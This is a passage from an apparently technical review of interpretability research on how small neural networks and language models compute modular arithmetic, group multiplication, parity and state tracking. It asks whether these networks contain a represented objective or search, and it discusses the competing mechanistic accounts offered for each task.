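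Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that these are separate algorithms. They compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the input to the neurons formed the same filled disc, which results from adding the two points on the circle. In a network that receives the two inputs side by side, the shape was instead a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so on this account all the networks use versions of one method. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

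If they are right, the usual description of the middle step needs correcting, even for the best-studied network in the field. Accounts of larger networks therefore call for caution, since they are much harder to check. Whether the network multiplies or takes midpoints, it computes the sum's position from the two inputs without searching through possible answers.

### Multiplication in the right coordinates

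Power and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a multiplication table modulo a prime is an addition table with the symbols renamed. Even so, networks that grok this multiplication at first seemed to do something messier, with every frequency present at once. The renaming replaces each number with an exponent. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run through 1, 2, 4 and 3, so these numbers have the exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5. Exponents start again from zero at 4, so 5 becomes 1, and the number with exponent 1 is 2, which equals 12 modulo 5.

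Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, ordered the numbers from 1 to 112 by their exponents as powers of 3 modulo 113 and repeated the frequency analysis on a network that had grokked multiplication. With this ordering, the number of neurons that followed a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512, and the input weights concentrated on four frequencies. The network multiplies by adding exponents as angles. About 80% of training runs with different random starting weights led to this mechanism. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for addition because it comes from the fit of these patterns rather than from ablations.

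When the modulus is not prime, multiplication by some nonzero numbers cannot be undone. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so the result does not determine the first factor. Chen and colleagues studied multiplication modulo 165, where this happens often. Their evidence suggests that the network first sorts products by the factors they share with 165 and then uses angles within each class. Researchers also disagree about what networks compute for operations in which the order of the inputs matters, such as combining permutations.

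Nguyen's result shows that researchers missed the structure because they analysed the weights in an unsuitable order. A failure to find search in some larger network could have the same cause. The verdict on modular addition rests on a positive account of how the network gets its answers, not on a failure to find search.

### Grokking depends on the details

Correct answers on held-out cells do not guarantee that a network contains the textbook circuit. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on sums modulo 10 and similar tasks, and counted a run as grokked if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out cells. In the runs that generalized, the input weights did not place the digits on a neat circle. The outputs were more periodic than in runs that memorized, but Ootani notes that this is partly true by definition, since the correct answers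 are periodic.

Whether a run grokked depended on the weight decay and on how much of the table was used for training. With no weight decay, 20% of runs grokked. The share rose to 27% and then 90% as Ootani increased the weight decay, but fell to zero at the highest setting. On the task $ab+cd$ modulo 10, no run succeeded when trained on about 8% of the cells, but every run succeeded with 40%, so the failures at 8% did not show that the network was incapable of learning the task.

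Even rounding errors could decide whether a run succeeded. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore the last digits of the result. When Ootani went from one thread to four, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure, although the total number of successes changed little, from 74 to 81. Ootani does not claim that larger networks are equally sensitive. But this is a reason to doubt explanations of why one particular run generalized, such as that it discovered a goal or a better strategy, because a change in rounding could have produced the opposite result.

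### Addition inside a language model

Unlike the small networks, which only do arithmetic, language models learn to add as one skill among many, from general text rather than from an addition table. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a freely downloadable model with eight billion weights. They gave it plain sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

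To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle of months, even though it represents their names that way. Researchers demonstrated this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one question into another. When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, this copying produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

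The addition takes place largely in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer. They fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, as one would expect of a model trained on numbers in decimal notation. For 18 + 4, one group responds to the result being even, another to its remainder of 2 on division by 5, and together the groups single out 22. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer, with the model's other layers intact, left accuracy at 86%. The model uses the same neurons for calculations with months, weekdays and hours.

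The model can add correctly and still get one of these questions wrong. Among the month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplant revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the error arose later, when the model converted a number like 30 into a month.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not analyse the conversion step, but other papers report similar results. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models add with a version of the Clock algorithm in which numbers lie along a helix rather than a circle. In one of them, GPT-J, the middle layers build the helix position of the sum and later layers read it off. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found the same decimal periods in fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and they were more pronounced there than in the original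 model.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion after studying four models, including Llama3-8B, the predecessor of the model that Feucht and colleagues studied. They hold that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. They assigned 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. Switching off all the neurons for a single pattern lowered accuracy on problems that matched it by only 29 points on average, from 95%, because other patterns still supported the right answer.

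Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the model sometimes fails. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the problems it got right, but together those neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly, a kind of failure that an exact algorithm would not have.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. One describes a neuron that responds to even results as a heuristic, and the other describes it as part of the period-2 group. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two such neurons, the model's probability shifted to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, as both accounts would predict. The accounts differ mainly over whether these neurons form a system. For small sums, the evidence favours Feucht and colleagues, because a few neurons with regular periods carry out most of the computation in their layer. Nikankin and colleagues covered all four arithmetic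 operations and numbers up to 1,000, and they regard the periodic features as only part of a larger mechanism. Both can be right if the model has a fairly systematic core for addition, supplemented by looser rules. That would fit Queloz and Beckmann's argument in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) that the outputs of language models come from "coalitions of parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability".

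On either account, the model adds without using a represented objective to compare possible sums. This conclusion applies only to the addition mechanism, not to the whole model. Suppose an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B has to choose the cheapest of three delivery plans. It may use the 28 neurons to total each plan's costs. If it then compares the totals and keeps the lowest, it is searching by an objective, even though the addition circuit has no objective. In Barnett's switch-case agent, by contrast, only the subroutine searched. The delivery agent could also have the intended objective and still pick the wrong plan because it added incorrectly.

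## Group multiplication: competing accounts of the same networks

Small networks can also grok operations that, unlike addition, can give a different result when the inputs are swapped. One example is combining reorderings of a few objects. Two research teams examined the same kind of network trained on this operation and described different algorithms.

A permutation is a reordering of objects, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The result can depend on which comes first. If three objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB.

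The six permutations of three objects form a group. In a group, combining any two members gives a member, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The operation must also be associative, so when three members are combined in order, either neighbouring pair can be combined first. The integers modulo 113 also form a group under addition. Much of the research concerns S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects, whose multiplication table has 14,400 cells. As in the addition experiments, the networks train on some of these cells and have to predict the rest.

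### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn permutations into matrices, which are square grids of numbers. One way to write a permutation as a matrix is to put a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if place $i$ receives the object from place $j$, and a 0 everywhere else. If $P$ swaps the first two objects and $Q$ swaps the last two, the example above becomes

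$$QP=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The swap that happens first goes on the right. In the product, place 1 receives the object from place 2, which is B. The other two rows give C and A, so the result is again BCA.

On this account, the network converts its inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

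$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. For the matrices above, the trace equals the number of places where the candidate and the product have the same object. BCA, the right answer, scores 3. BAC, ACB and CBA each match it in one place and score 1, while ABC and CAB score 0.

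A representation of a group is a set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's members. The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two representations. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, whose trace is always one less than the number of matching places. The other is a single number, 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and their traces give the cosines in the Clock algorithm.

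The traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and discarding everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the part that came from the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.23, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. The researchers could also recover the matrix of the product from the neurons' activity. They found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups. The representations a network learned, and how many it learned, varied with its random starting weights.

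### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects. They found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the numbers 1 and −1. They concluded that its neurons respond to whether a permutation belongs to certain sets.

These sets are cosets. Each is built from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the full one. For example, all the permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives a coset, the set of all permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

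One of their example neurons tests whether the product belongs to this coset. The permutation that acts first moves the object from place 5 to some intermediate place. The permutation that acts next brings an object to place 1 from some place. The object from place 5 ends up in place 1 only if those two places are the same. Each permutation contributes a number that depends on the place:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
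|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts first: moves the object from place 5 to | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Acts next: fills place 1 from | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron adds the two numbers, and they cancel exactly when the places match. A positive sum counts against every candidate answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1. These neurons output zero for negative sums, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to cover those cases. There are 25 pairs of starting and final places, and together such tests identify each of the 120 permutations.

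Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks. In over 99% of the neurons, activity varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and most of these neurons hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S5. Stander and colleagues also changed the neurons so that a negative sum produced a positive output instead of zero. This should help if neurons test for cosets, since every nonzero sum then counts as evidence. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which they say the matrix account does not predict.

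The two accounts were hard to tell apart because they predict almost the same scores. BAC and BCA share a coset because both put B first. The number of cosets of this kind that a candidate shares with the product equals the number of places where the two match, and the trace of the 4 × 4 matrices is that number minus one. Stander and colleagues therefore regard the good fit with traces as a by-product of counting cosets.

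### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two teams had each found part of the same structure. For three objects, the structure is an equilateral triangle with one corner per object, and each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle. A matrix describes the whole movement, while where a given corner lands determines a coset. For S5, the typical shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions.

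On this account, a neuron's input weights encode how far a moved corner lies along one fixed direction. The weights therefore fit both a representation and a family of cosets, and Wu and colleagues proved that any weights with both properties must have this form. Wu and colleagues also specified how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account had done fully. This explained why networks in the 2023 paper learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable shape has five corners for the common set and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one.

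Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by trying to prove how accurate each network is. Their program builds an idealized network that follows an explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then finds the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The share of input pairs that pass this test is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation is wrong, though a poor explanation gives a low bound.

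Running a network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it shortens the proof of accuracy. Across 100 networks trained on S5, exhaustive testing took 2.20 seconds on average and gave an accuracy of 100%. Proofs based on the corner account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and not useful for roughly half. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. The matrix account also gave no useful bound, because it doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

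A bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the method for turning the explanation into a proof may give too low a bound. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many of them did depart from the corner account. In some, for example, a direction varied between neurons when it should have been the same for all of them. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. This exposed a weakness in the earlier experiments, because although an intervention can count strongly against an explanation when its prediction fails, a successful prediction may fit rival explanations too.

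Recent theory supports part of what the competing accounts agree on. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single representation. The proof assumes neurons that square their input and an idealized form of training on the complete table, so it does not explain how networks fill in missing cells. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks in a related set-up learn the representations one at a time.

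### How much a failure to find an objective shows

The three accounts differ on how the network computes a product, but none includes a represented objective or a search for the answer. The network does not search whichever account is right, because candidate answers come in only at the output, after a single layer of neurons has processed the two inputs. As in modular addition, the network therefore cannot try a candidate and react to the result.

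That argument does not apply to networks with many layers, or to language models that build on their own earlier output. For these, a claim that researchers found no objective is only as strong as the share of the network's behaviour that they can explain. If an explanation covers 95% of a model's decisions, a search could still run only in the other 5%. A proof of accuracy would not by itself rule out search, since a network that found correct products by searching would also be accurate.

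The dispute over S5 shows how hard such explanations are to get right. The researchers disagreed even though they could inspect every weight, test every possible input and draw on a well-developed branch of mathematics. Larger models offer none of these advantages in full. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that explanations of this kind are often incomplete and take much more work for large models. Proofs do not easily solve this problem, because researchers have so far written them by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

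### Symbols that change meaning

The networks described so far learn one table with fixed symbols, so they cannot apply what they have learned to a new group. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-layer transformer trained on sequences of up to 200 facts such as $pq=r$. The symbols changed meaning between sequences, so $p$ could be the identity in one and a rotation in the next. The network had to work out each answer from earlier facts in the same sequence.

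Training covered addition modulo 3 to 10 and the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon. Given enough facts, the network was nearly perfect even when neither the fact being tested nor its mirror image had appeared earlier. It did about as well on three eight-member groups that were absent from training. Generalizing to new groups is out-of-distribution in a stricter sense than filling in random cells of a table seen in training.

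Todd and colleagues identified several mechanisms behind these results. If the fact being asked about has already appeared, one component of the network copies its answer. If only the fact with the two symbols reversed has appeared, the same component copies that answer, which can be wrong when order matters. On questions that involve the identity, a second component raises the scores of both symbols in the question. The copying component then lowers the score of the symbol that earlier facts have shown to be the identity, leaving the other as the answer.

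The most elaborate mechanism works by elimination, as in sudoku. In a group's multiplication table, every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Suppose a group has the members $p$, $q$ and $r$, and the network must find $pq$. The fact $pp=q$ rules out $q$, because $p$ cannot give the same result with two different partners. The fact $qq=p$ rules out $p$ in the same way, so the answer is $r$. The researchers found that one part of the network's activity encodes the members of the group and another encodes the excluded symbols. When they copied the part encoding the members from one sequence into another, the network gave the answer predicted for the new combination in 99.8% of cases.

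This comes closer to search than anything in the addition networks, because the network represents a set of candidates and eliminates some of them. But it does so by reading from earlier facts which symbols are excluded and lowering their scores, without testing how well each candidate does. Even if this counts as search, its objective would be to find a symbol that the row and column do not yet contain, which is a goal only within the puzzle.

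The explanation is also incomplete. On questions that copying cannot answer, the network's accuracy averaged 87.3% over sequences of different lengths. Simple programs that imitate the proposed mechanisms could solve 84.7% of these questions, but 16.9 points of that come from chaining facts together by associativity, and the network got only about 60% of questions designed to test this right. The identity and sudoku mechanisms, which the researchers confirmed by intervening in the network, account for the remaining 67.8 points. It is less clear how the network gets its other correct answers.

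The network's results on tables that are not groups fit this picture. It did well on semigroups, which are associative but need not have an identity or a way to undo each member. On quasigroups, which keep the sudoku property but need not be associative, accuracy reached at most 50% overall, but it reached 100% with about 50 facts on the questions that elimination alone could settle. On arbitrary tables, known as magmas, accuracy was close to zero, but there the known cells give no information about the missing one. The network's success thus depends on whether the rules it learned hold for the new table, so its failures on quasigroups and magmas can be explained without attributing a goal to it.

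### What networks learn about a group

A network can multiply correctly without having learned facts about the group that a mathematician would find obvious. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained on a single group had learned such facts. For modular addition, they found modest signs that the networks treat $a+b$ and $b+a$ as equivalent. When they left a number out of training entirely, the networks' answers for the two orders still agreed more often than chance, although they were usually wrong.

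Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treat the identity as special. If a symbol $g$ was missing from training, no network could reliably answer that combining it with the identity gives $g$. A person would find this easy, but it is a harsh test for a network whose symbols have fixed meanings, because the network has learned nothing about $g$. The transformer in *In-Context Algebra* did learn to use the identity, in a task where it had to work out each symbol's role afresh. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may have learned something about the identity that the tests could not detect.

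The evidence on subgroups was mixed. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether both inputs belonged to a particular subgroup. It usually did better than a classifier trained to do the same for a random set of the same size, even though the network's training data contained no information about subgroups. But the results varied between runs, and in some networks that had learned to multiply accurately, the classifier did little better than guessing.

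## Parity: correct answers on sequences far longer than any in training

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. It equals the sum of the digits modulo 2. The table for that addition has only four cells, but a string can have any length, so a network also has to apply the table the right number of times.

Parity is hard to learn because changing any one digit flips the answer, so a learner can't assume that similar strings have the same answer. Nearly correct rules don't help either, since a rule that counts the ones in the first nine digits of a random ten-digit string but ignores the last digit is right only half the time.

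### Sparse parity on strings of fixed length

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies sparse parity, a version of the task in which only a few digits count. For example, the answer might be the parity of three digits in a 50-digit string, with no indication of which three. There are 19,600 possible sets of three. A guess with two of the right digits and one wrong one still matches the answer only half the time, so its accuracy does not show that it is close.

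Small networks of many designs learned the task anyway. Their accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million training runs, which suggests that training wasn't trying combinations at random, even though the abrupt rise makes it look that way. A random search would sometimes have found the right combination early. The time a network needed also depended mostly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it received.

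Their analysis suggests that the networks progress gradually instead. From the start, gradient descent adjusts the weights for the relevant digits slightly differently from those for the other digits, and further training amplifies the difference. The researchers could detect this difference while accuracy was still at chance. When they limited the number of training examples, the networks grokked.

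Training solves the search problem of finding the relevant digits and stores the result in the network's weights, so the finished network does not need to search for them again. The network accepts strings of only one length, so testing it cannot show whether it has learned to continue a computation for longer than it did in training.

### A network trained on ten digits and tested on ten thousand

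The 2025 experiment by van Rossem and Saxe uses streaming parity, in which digits arrive one at a time and the string can go on indefinitely. Their network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates the list by the same rule whenever a digit arrives. The list has 100 numbers, and an output layer converts it into an answer.

Training used every string of up to ten digits, about 2,000 in all. The network also gave correct answers on much longer strings, in tests of up to 10,000 digits.

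To find out how the network did this, the researchers described it as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state after each input. Parity needs two states, Even and Odd. The automaton starts in Even, stays in its current state when it reads a 0, and switches when it reads a 1. It processes the string 1011 as follows.

| Digit read | State before | State after | Answer so far |
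|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | Odd | 1 |
| 0 | Odd | Odd | 1 |
| 1 | Odd | Even | 0 |
| 1 | Even | Odd | 1 |

The final answer is 1, which is correct because the string has three ones. Adding another 9,996 digits to the string would require no new rule, because the automaton has only four transitions and all of them occur in strings of two digits.

The automaton moves from its current state to the next without comparing candidates, scoring them or preferring Even to Odd. The network's output layer does score the two answers, but, as in modular addition, only after the result is settled, and the scores don't affect the next update. Parity is therefore an even clearer example than modular addition of a general algorithm without search. Nothing in the automaton represents the objective of reaching the correct parity. This is a behavioural objective, which someone might attribute to the network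 after seeing only its correct answers a thousand times beyond its training range.

### From a tree of memorized answers to a finite automaton

Extracting the automaton from the network is fairly simple. The hidden state that each string leads to becomes a state of the automaton. Feeding in one more digit gives the transition to the next state, and the output layer gives the answer for each state. If two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network will give the same answers for both whatever digits follow. In practice, van Rossem and Saxe counted two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was below 1% of the typical spread.

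They repeated the extraction throughout training. At first, the small random weights kept the hidden states close together, so the automaton had few states and gave arbitrary answers. It then grew into a tree that branched at every digit and had a separate state for each training string. This tree is a lookup table, with no branches for strings longer than those in training.

States began to merge around the time the training loss reached zero. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, which made the automaton finite and fixed the network's answers for strings of any length. The error on test strings then fell suddenly at all lengths at once. The finished automaton still had many more than two states, but a standard procedure for combining duplicate states reduced it to the two-state automaton.

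The mergers occur even though the tree gets the training strings right in the end without them. The explanation depends on continuity, meaning that similar hidden states produce similar outputs. Suppose that 0110 and 1001 have similar hidden states, and that the network correctly answers 0 for the first but not yet for the second. Moving the second hidden state towards the first also moves its answer towards 0. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the training loss by bringing the two together, without any reward for handling longer strings.

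A network can safely merge two strings only if they require the same answers after every possible continuation. In a task such as reporting whether a string ends in 11, the strings 0 and 1 both require the answer "no", but adding a 1 gives 01 and 11, which require different answers. A network that merged 0 and 1 would get one of these wrong, so the training loss keeps them apart. In parity, two strings that require the same answer will still do so after any continuation, because each new digit affects both in the same way.

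The experiment supports this. During training, 103,460 pairs merged, and all of them agreed on all later outputs. About half of all pairs of strings have opposite parity, so indiscriminate merging would have produced many errors. The average distance between hidden states increased throughout training, so they did not simply shrink towards a single point.

### When states merge

For two nearby hidden states, a simplified model of training gives the squared distance $d^2$ at which they end up:

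$$d^2=\frac{A}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4}+B^2}$$

$B$ measures how much the correct answers for the two strings differ over the continuations in the training data, and is zero if they always agree. $A$ is the initial squared distance between the strings' states minus a term that grows with the number of those continuations. If $B=0$ and $A=-4$, the squared distance $d^2$ is $-2+2=0$, and the states merge. If $A=4$, $d^2=4$ and they stay apart. Any disagreement between the answers also keeps the states apart. For example, if $A=-4$ and $B=1$, $d^2$ is about 0.24.

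For strings that agree, van Rossem and Saxe reduce the condition for merging to roughly

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations the two strings share in the training data, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $m$ is the length of the shorter string. $G$, which is below 1, is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each update, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the type of network. The condition therefore requires enough data and small enough starting weights.

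Longer strings also merge more easily. With $G=0.1$, adding a digit to both strings multiplies $G^{n-m}$ by ten, while the ten-digit limit on training strings only halves the number of continuations. Short strings may therefore keep separate states, which helps explain the duplicates in the finished automaton.

The researchers tested these conditions by varying the amount of data and the size of the starting weights. Accuracy on 100-digit strings jumped from 50% (chance) to 100% across a sharp boundary. All the networks fitted their training data, so training scores did not distinguish those that had memorized the answers from those that had learned the algorithm. In some cases, networks trained on the same data with the same objective had different outcomes because of their starting weights.

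The training used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues credit weight decay with removing the memorized answers in modular addition. Grokking and the merging of states can have different causes even when their accuracy curves look alike.

The model may also explain why the network builds a tree before it merges states. The network applies the update rule more times when it reads a longer string, so a change in the weights moves that string's hidden state faster. The hidden states of two strings of different lengths can therefore move apart before they merge, and in the experiment this happened more often when the lengths differed more.

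Recurrent networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to seven states showed similar behaviour. The theory is still a simplification, because it treats hidden states in pairs and leaves out noise and interactions among larger groups.

Much larger recurrent networks can also go far beyond their training range. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tasks that require a model to track changing variables. Some of the tasks generalize parity by repeatedly adding to a variable that returns to zero when it reaches a maximum. Recurrent networks with 275 million weights, trained on sequences of at most 256 updates, remained accurate on these tasks for sequences of up to 64,000. The paper proves that rounding makes it possible for one of the designs to compute parity. Earlier theory, which assumed exact arithmetic,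 had implied that this design could not. The accuracy scores do not show whether these networks formed automata by merging states.

### How language models track permutations

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, often fail on parity strings longer than those in training. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that they can compute parity without a running state by combining digits in pairs, then combining the pairs into fours, and so on. For the string 10110110, the four pairs have parities 1, 0, 1 and 1. Combining these gives 1 and 0 for the two halves, and then 1 for the whole string. Seven layers are enough for 128 digits, but each doubling of the length requires another layer.

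Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that some language models use a similar method for permutations. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 reorderings of three or five objects, and the models had to give the arrangement after each one. Some learned the "associative algorithm", which combines neighbouring permutations into longer and longer blocks. This works because the way the permutations are grouped doesn't change the result.

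Other models first computed the parity of the result as a shortcut. A permutation is also even or odd, depending on its number of swaps, and the parities of the individual permutations add up to the parity of the result. The models computed this sum in their early layers, with components that attended almost exclusively to the odd permutations. For three objects, knowing the parity rules out three of the six possible arrangements. The models then found the rest of the answer by combining blocks. The researchers call this the parity-associative algorithm.

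To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence and then restored parts of the model's original internal activity, layer by layer. In both kinds of model, the activity at more of the early positions stopped mattering in later layers, as expected if the final position had already absorbed the information there. But when the change altered the parity of the result, the models with the shortcut showed a different pattern, because they had computed the parity separately. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity gave matching results. The researchers found no evidence that the models simulated the permutations one at a time. They caution that their tests can rule out algorithms but cannot prove that a model follows one exactly.

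The shortcut tends to make generalization worse. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply, but the purely associative ones usually stayed accurate for longer sequences. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gradually increased the training length for five GPT-2 models. All five were perfect on sequences of 25 permutations. When the length rose to 50, the two associative models could already handle it, but the three with the shortcut could not.

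As sequences get longer, the models with the shortcut at first get the exact arrangement wrong but its parity right. This pattern arises because they compute parity separately and more reliably, though an observer might mistake it for a sign that they care about parity.

A model's design and starting weights mainly determined which algorithm it learned, but changing only the order of the training data could also affect this. Training a model on parity first led it to learn the shortcut, even when that kind of model otherwise tended to learn the associative algorithm.

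### Writing the state down

A transformer can also keep a running state by writing each intermediate result into its output and reading it back. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained networks to do this for mathematical groups with 60 elements. They found that each state had its own set of neurons in the late layers, and that different sequences leading to the same state activated nearly the same neurons.

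Each state the networks wrote depended almost entirely on the previous written state and the new input, as in the two-state automaton. When the previous state was wrong, accuracy on the next one fell to 1.7%, but errors earlier in the record hardly affected it.

This mechanism still did not generalize to longer sequences. A network trained on up to 20 inputs scored 99% on sequences of 20 inputs, 24% on 24 and 0% on 30, while a recurrent network stayed perfect. Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause. The network must also find the right input for each step, and it was trained to do this only on short sequences, so it may have picked the wrong inputs on longer ones even though its transition rule was correct.

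In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) made the task look more like programming by presenting permutations as lines of code that occasionally print a variable. Suitable recurrent networks still did well, and transformers still failed.

Current commercial models also have trouble with long sequences of updates. In the StateBench tests, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when each update gave a variable a new value. When updates added to a variable or swapped the values of two variables, accuracy fell to chance once the problems reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

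One likely reason is that an error at any step can change the answer, which also makes parity hard to learn. If a program ends by setting a variable to 4, mistakes about its earlier values do no harm, but a single missed addition or swap can make the final answer wrong. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained networks directly on swapping tasks and found that those in which more of the steps could affect the result were harder, even for networks that had learned the task at its training lengths.

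## Systematic errors on unseen inputs that involve no goal

A network's errors outside its training range can be so regular that a short formula predicts every one of them. Training always leaves some inputs uncovered, and a network's design can determine its outputs on those inputs even if the network contains no objective. Errors that always go in the same direction are therefore not enough to show that a network is pursuing a goal.

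### When one voter decides alone

In the voting example described earlier, three voters each vote +1 or −1, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The networks that Abbe and colleagues studied tend to learn

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$$

instead of the true majority. The two compare as follows.

| Votes | In training? | True majority | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
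| 1 and 2 both +1 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 2 disagree | Yes | Voter 3's vote | Voter 3's vote |
| 1 and 2 both −1, 3 votes −1 | No | −1 | −3 |
| 1 and 2 both −1, 3 votes +1 | No | −1 | +1 |

Whenever voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, the learned formula's result has the same sign as voter 3's vote because of which cases training left out. If training had instead left out the cases where voters 2 and 3 both vote −1, voter 1's vote would determine the sign in those cases. An observer who didn't know this might mistakenly conclude that the network favors voter 3.

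The pattern comes from a general tendency to learn the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high-degree terms. Any function of such votes is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of some of the votes, and a term's degree is the number of votes in it. A function's weight at a given degree is the sum of its squared coefficients at that degree. Abbe and colleagues rank the functions that fit the training data by their weight at the highest degree, using the next degree down to break ties. For any gap in the data, exactly one function ranks lowest, and they call it the minimum-degree interpolator. The true majority has a weight of 1/4 at degree three, from the term $-x_1x_2x_3/2$. The learned formula has no weight there, so it ranks lower, even though it has more weight at degree two.

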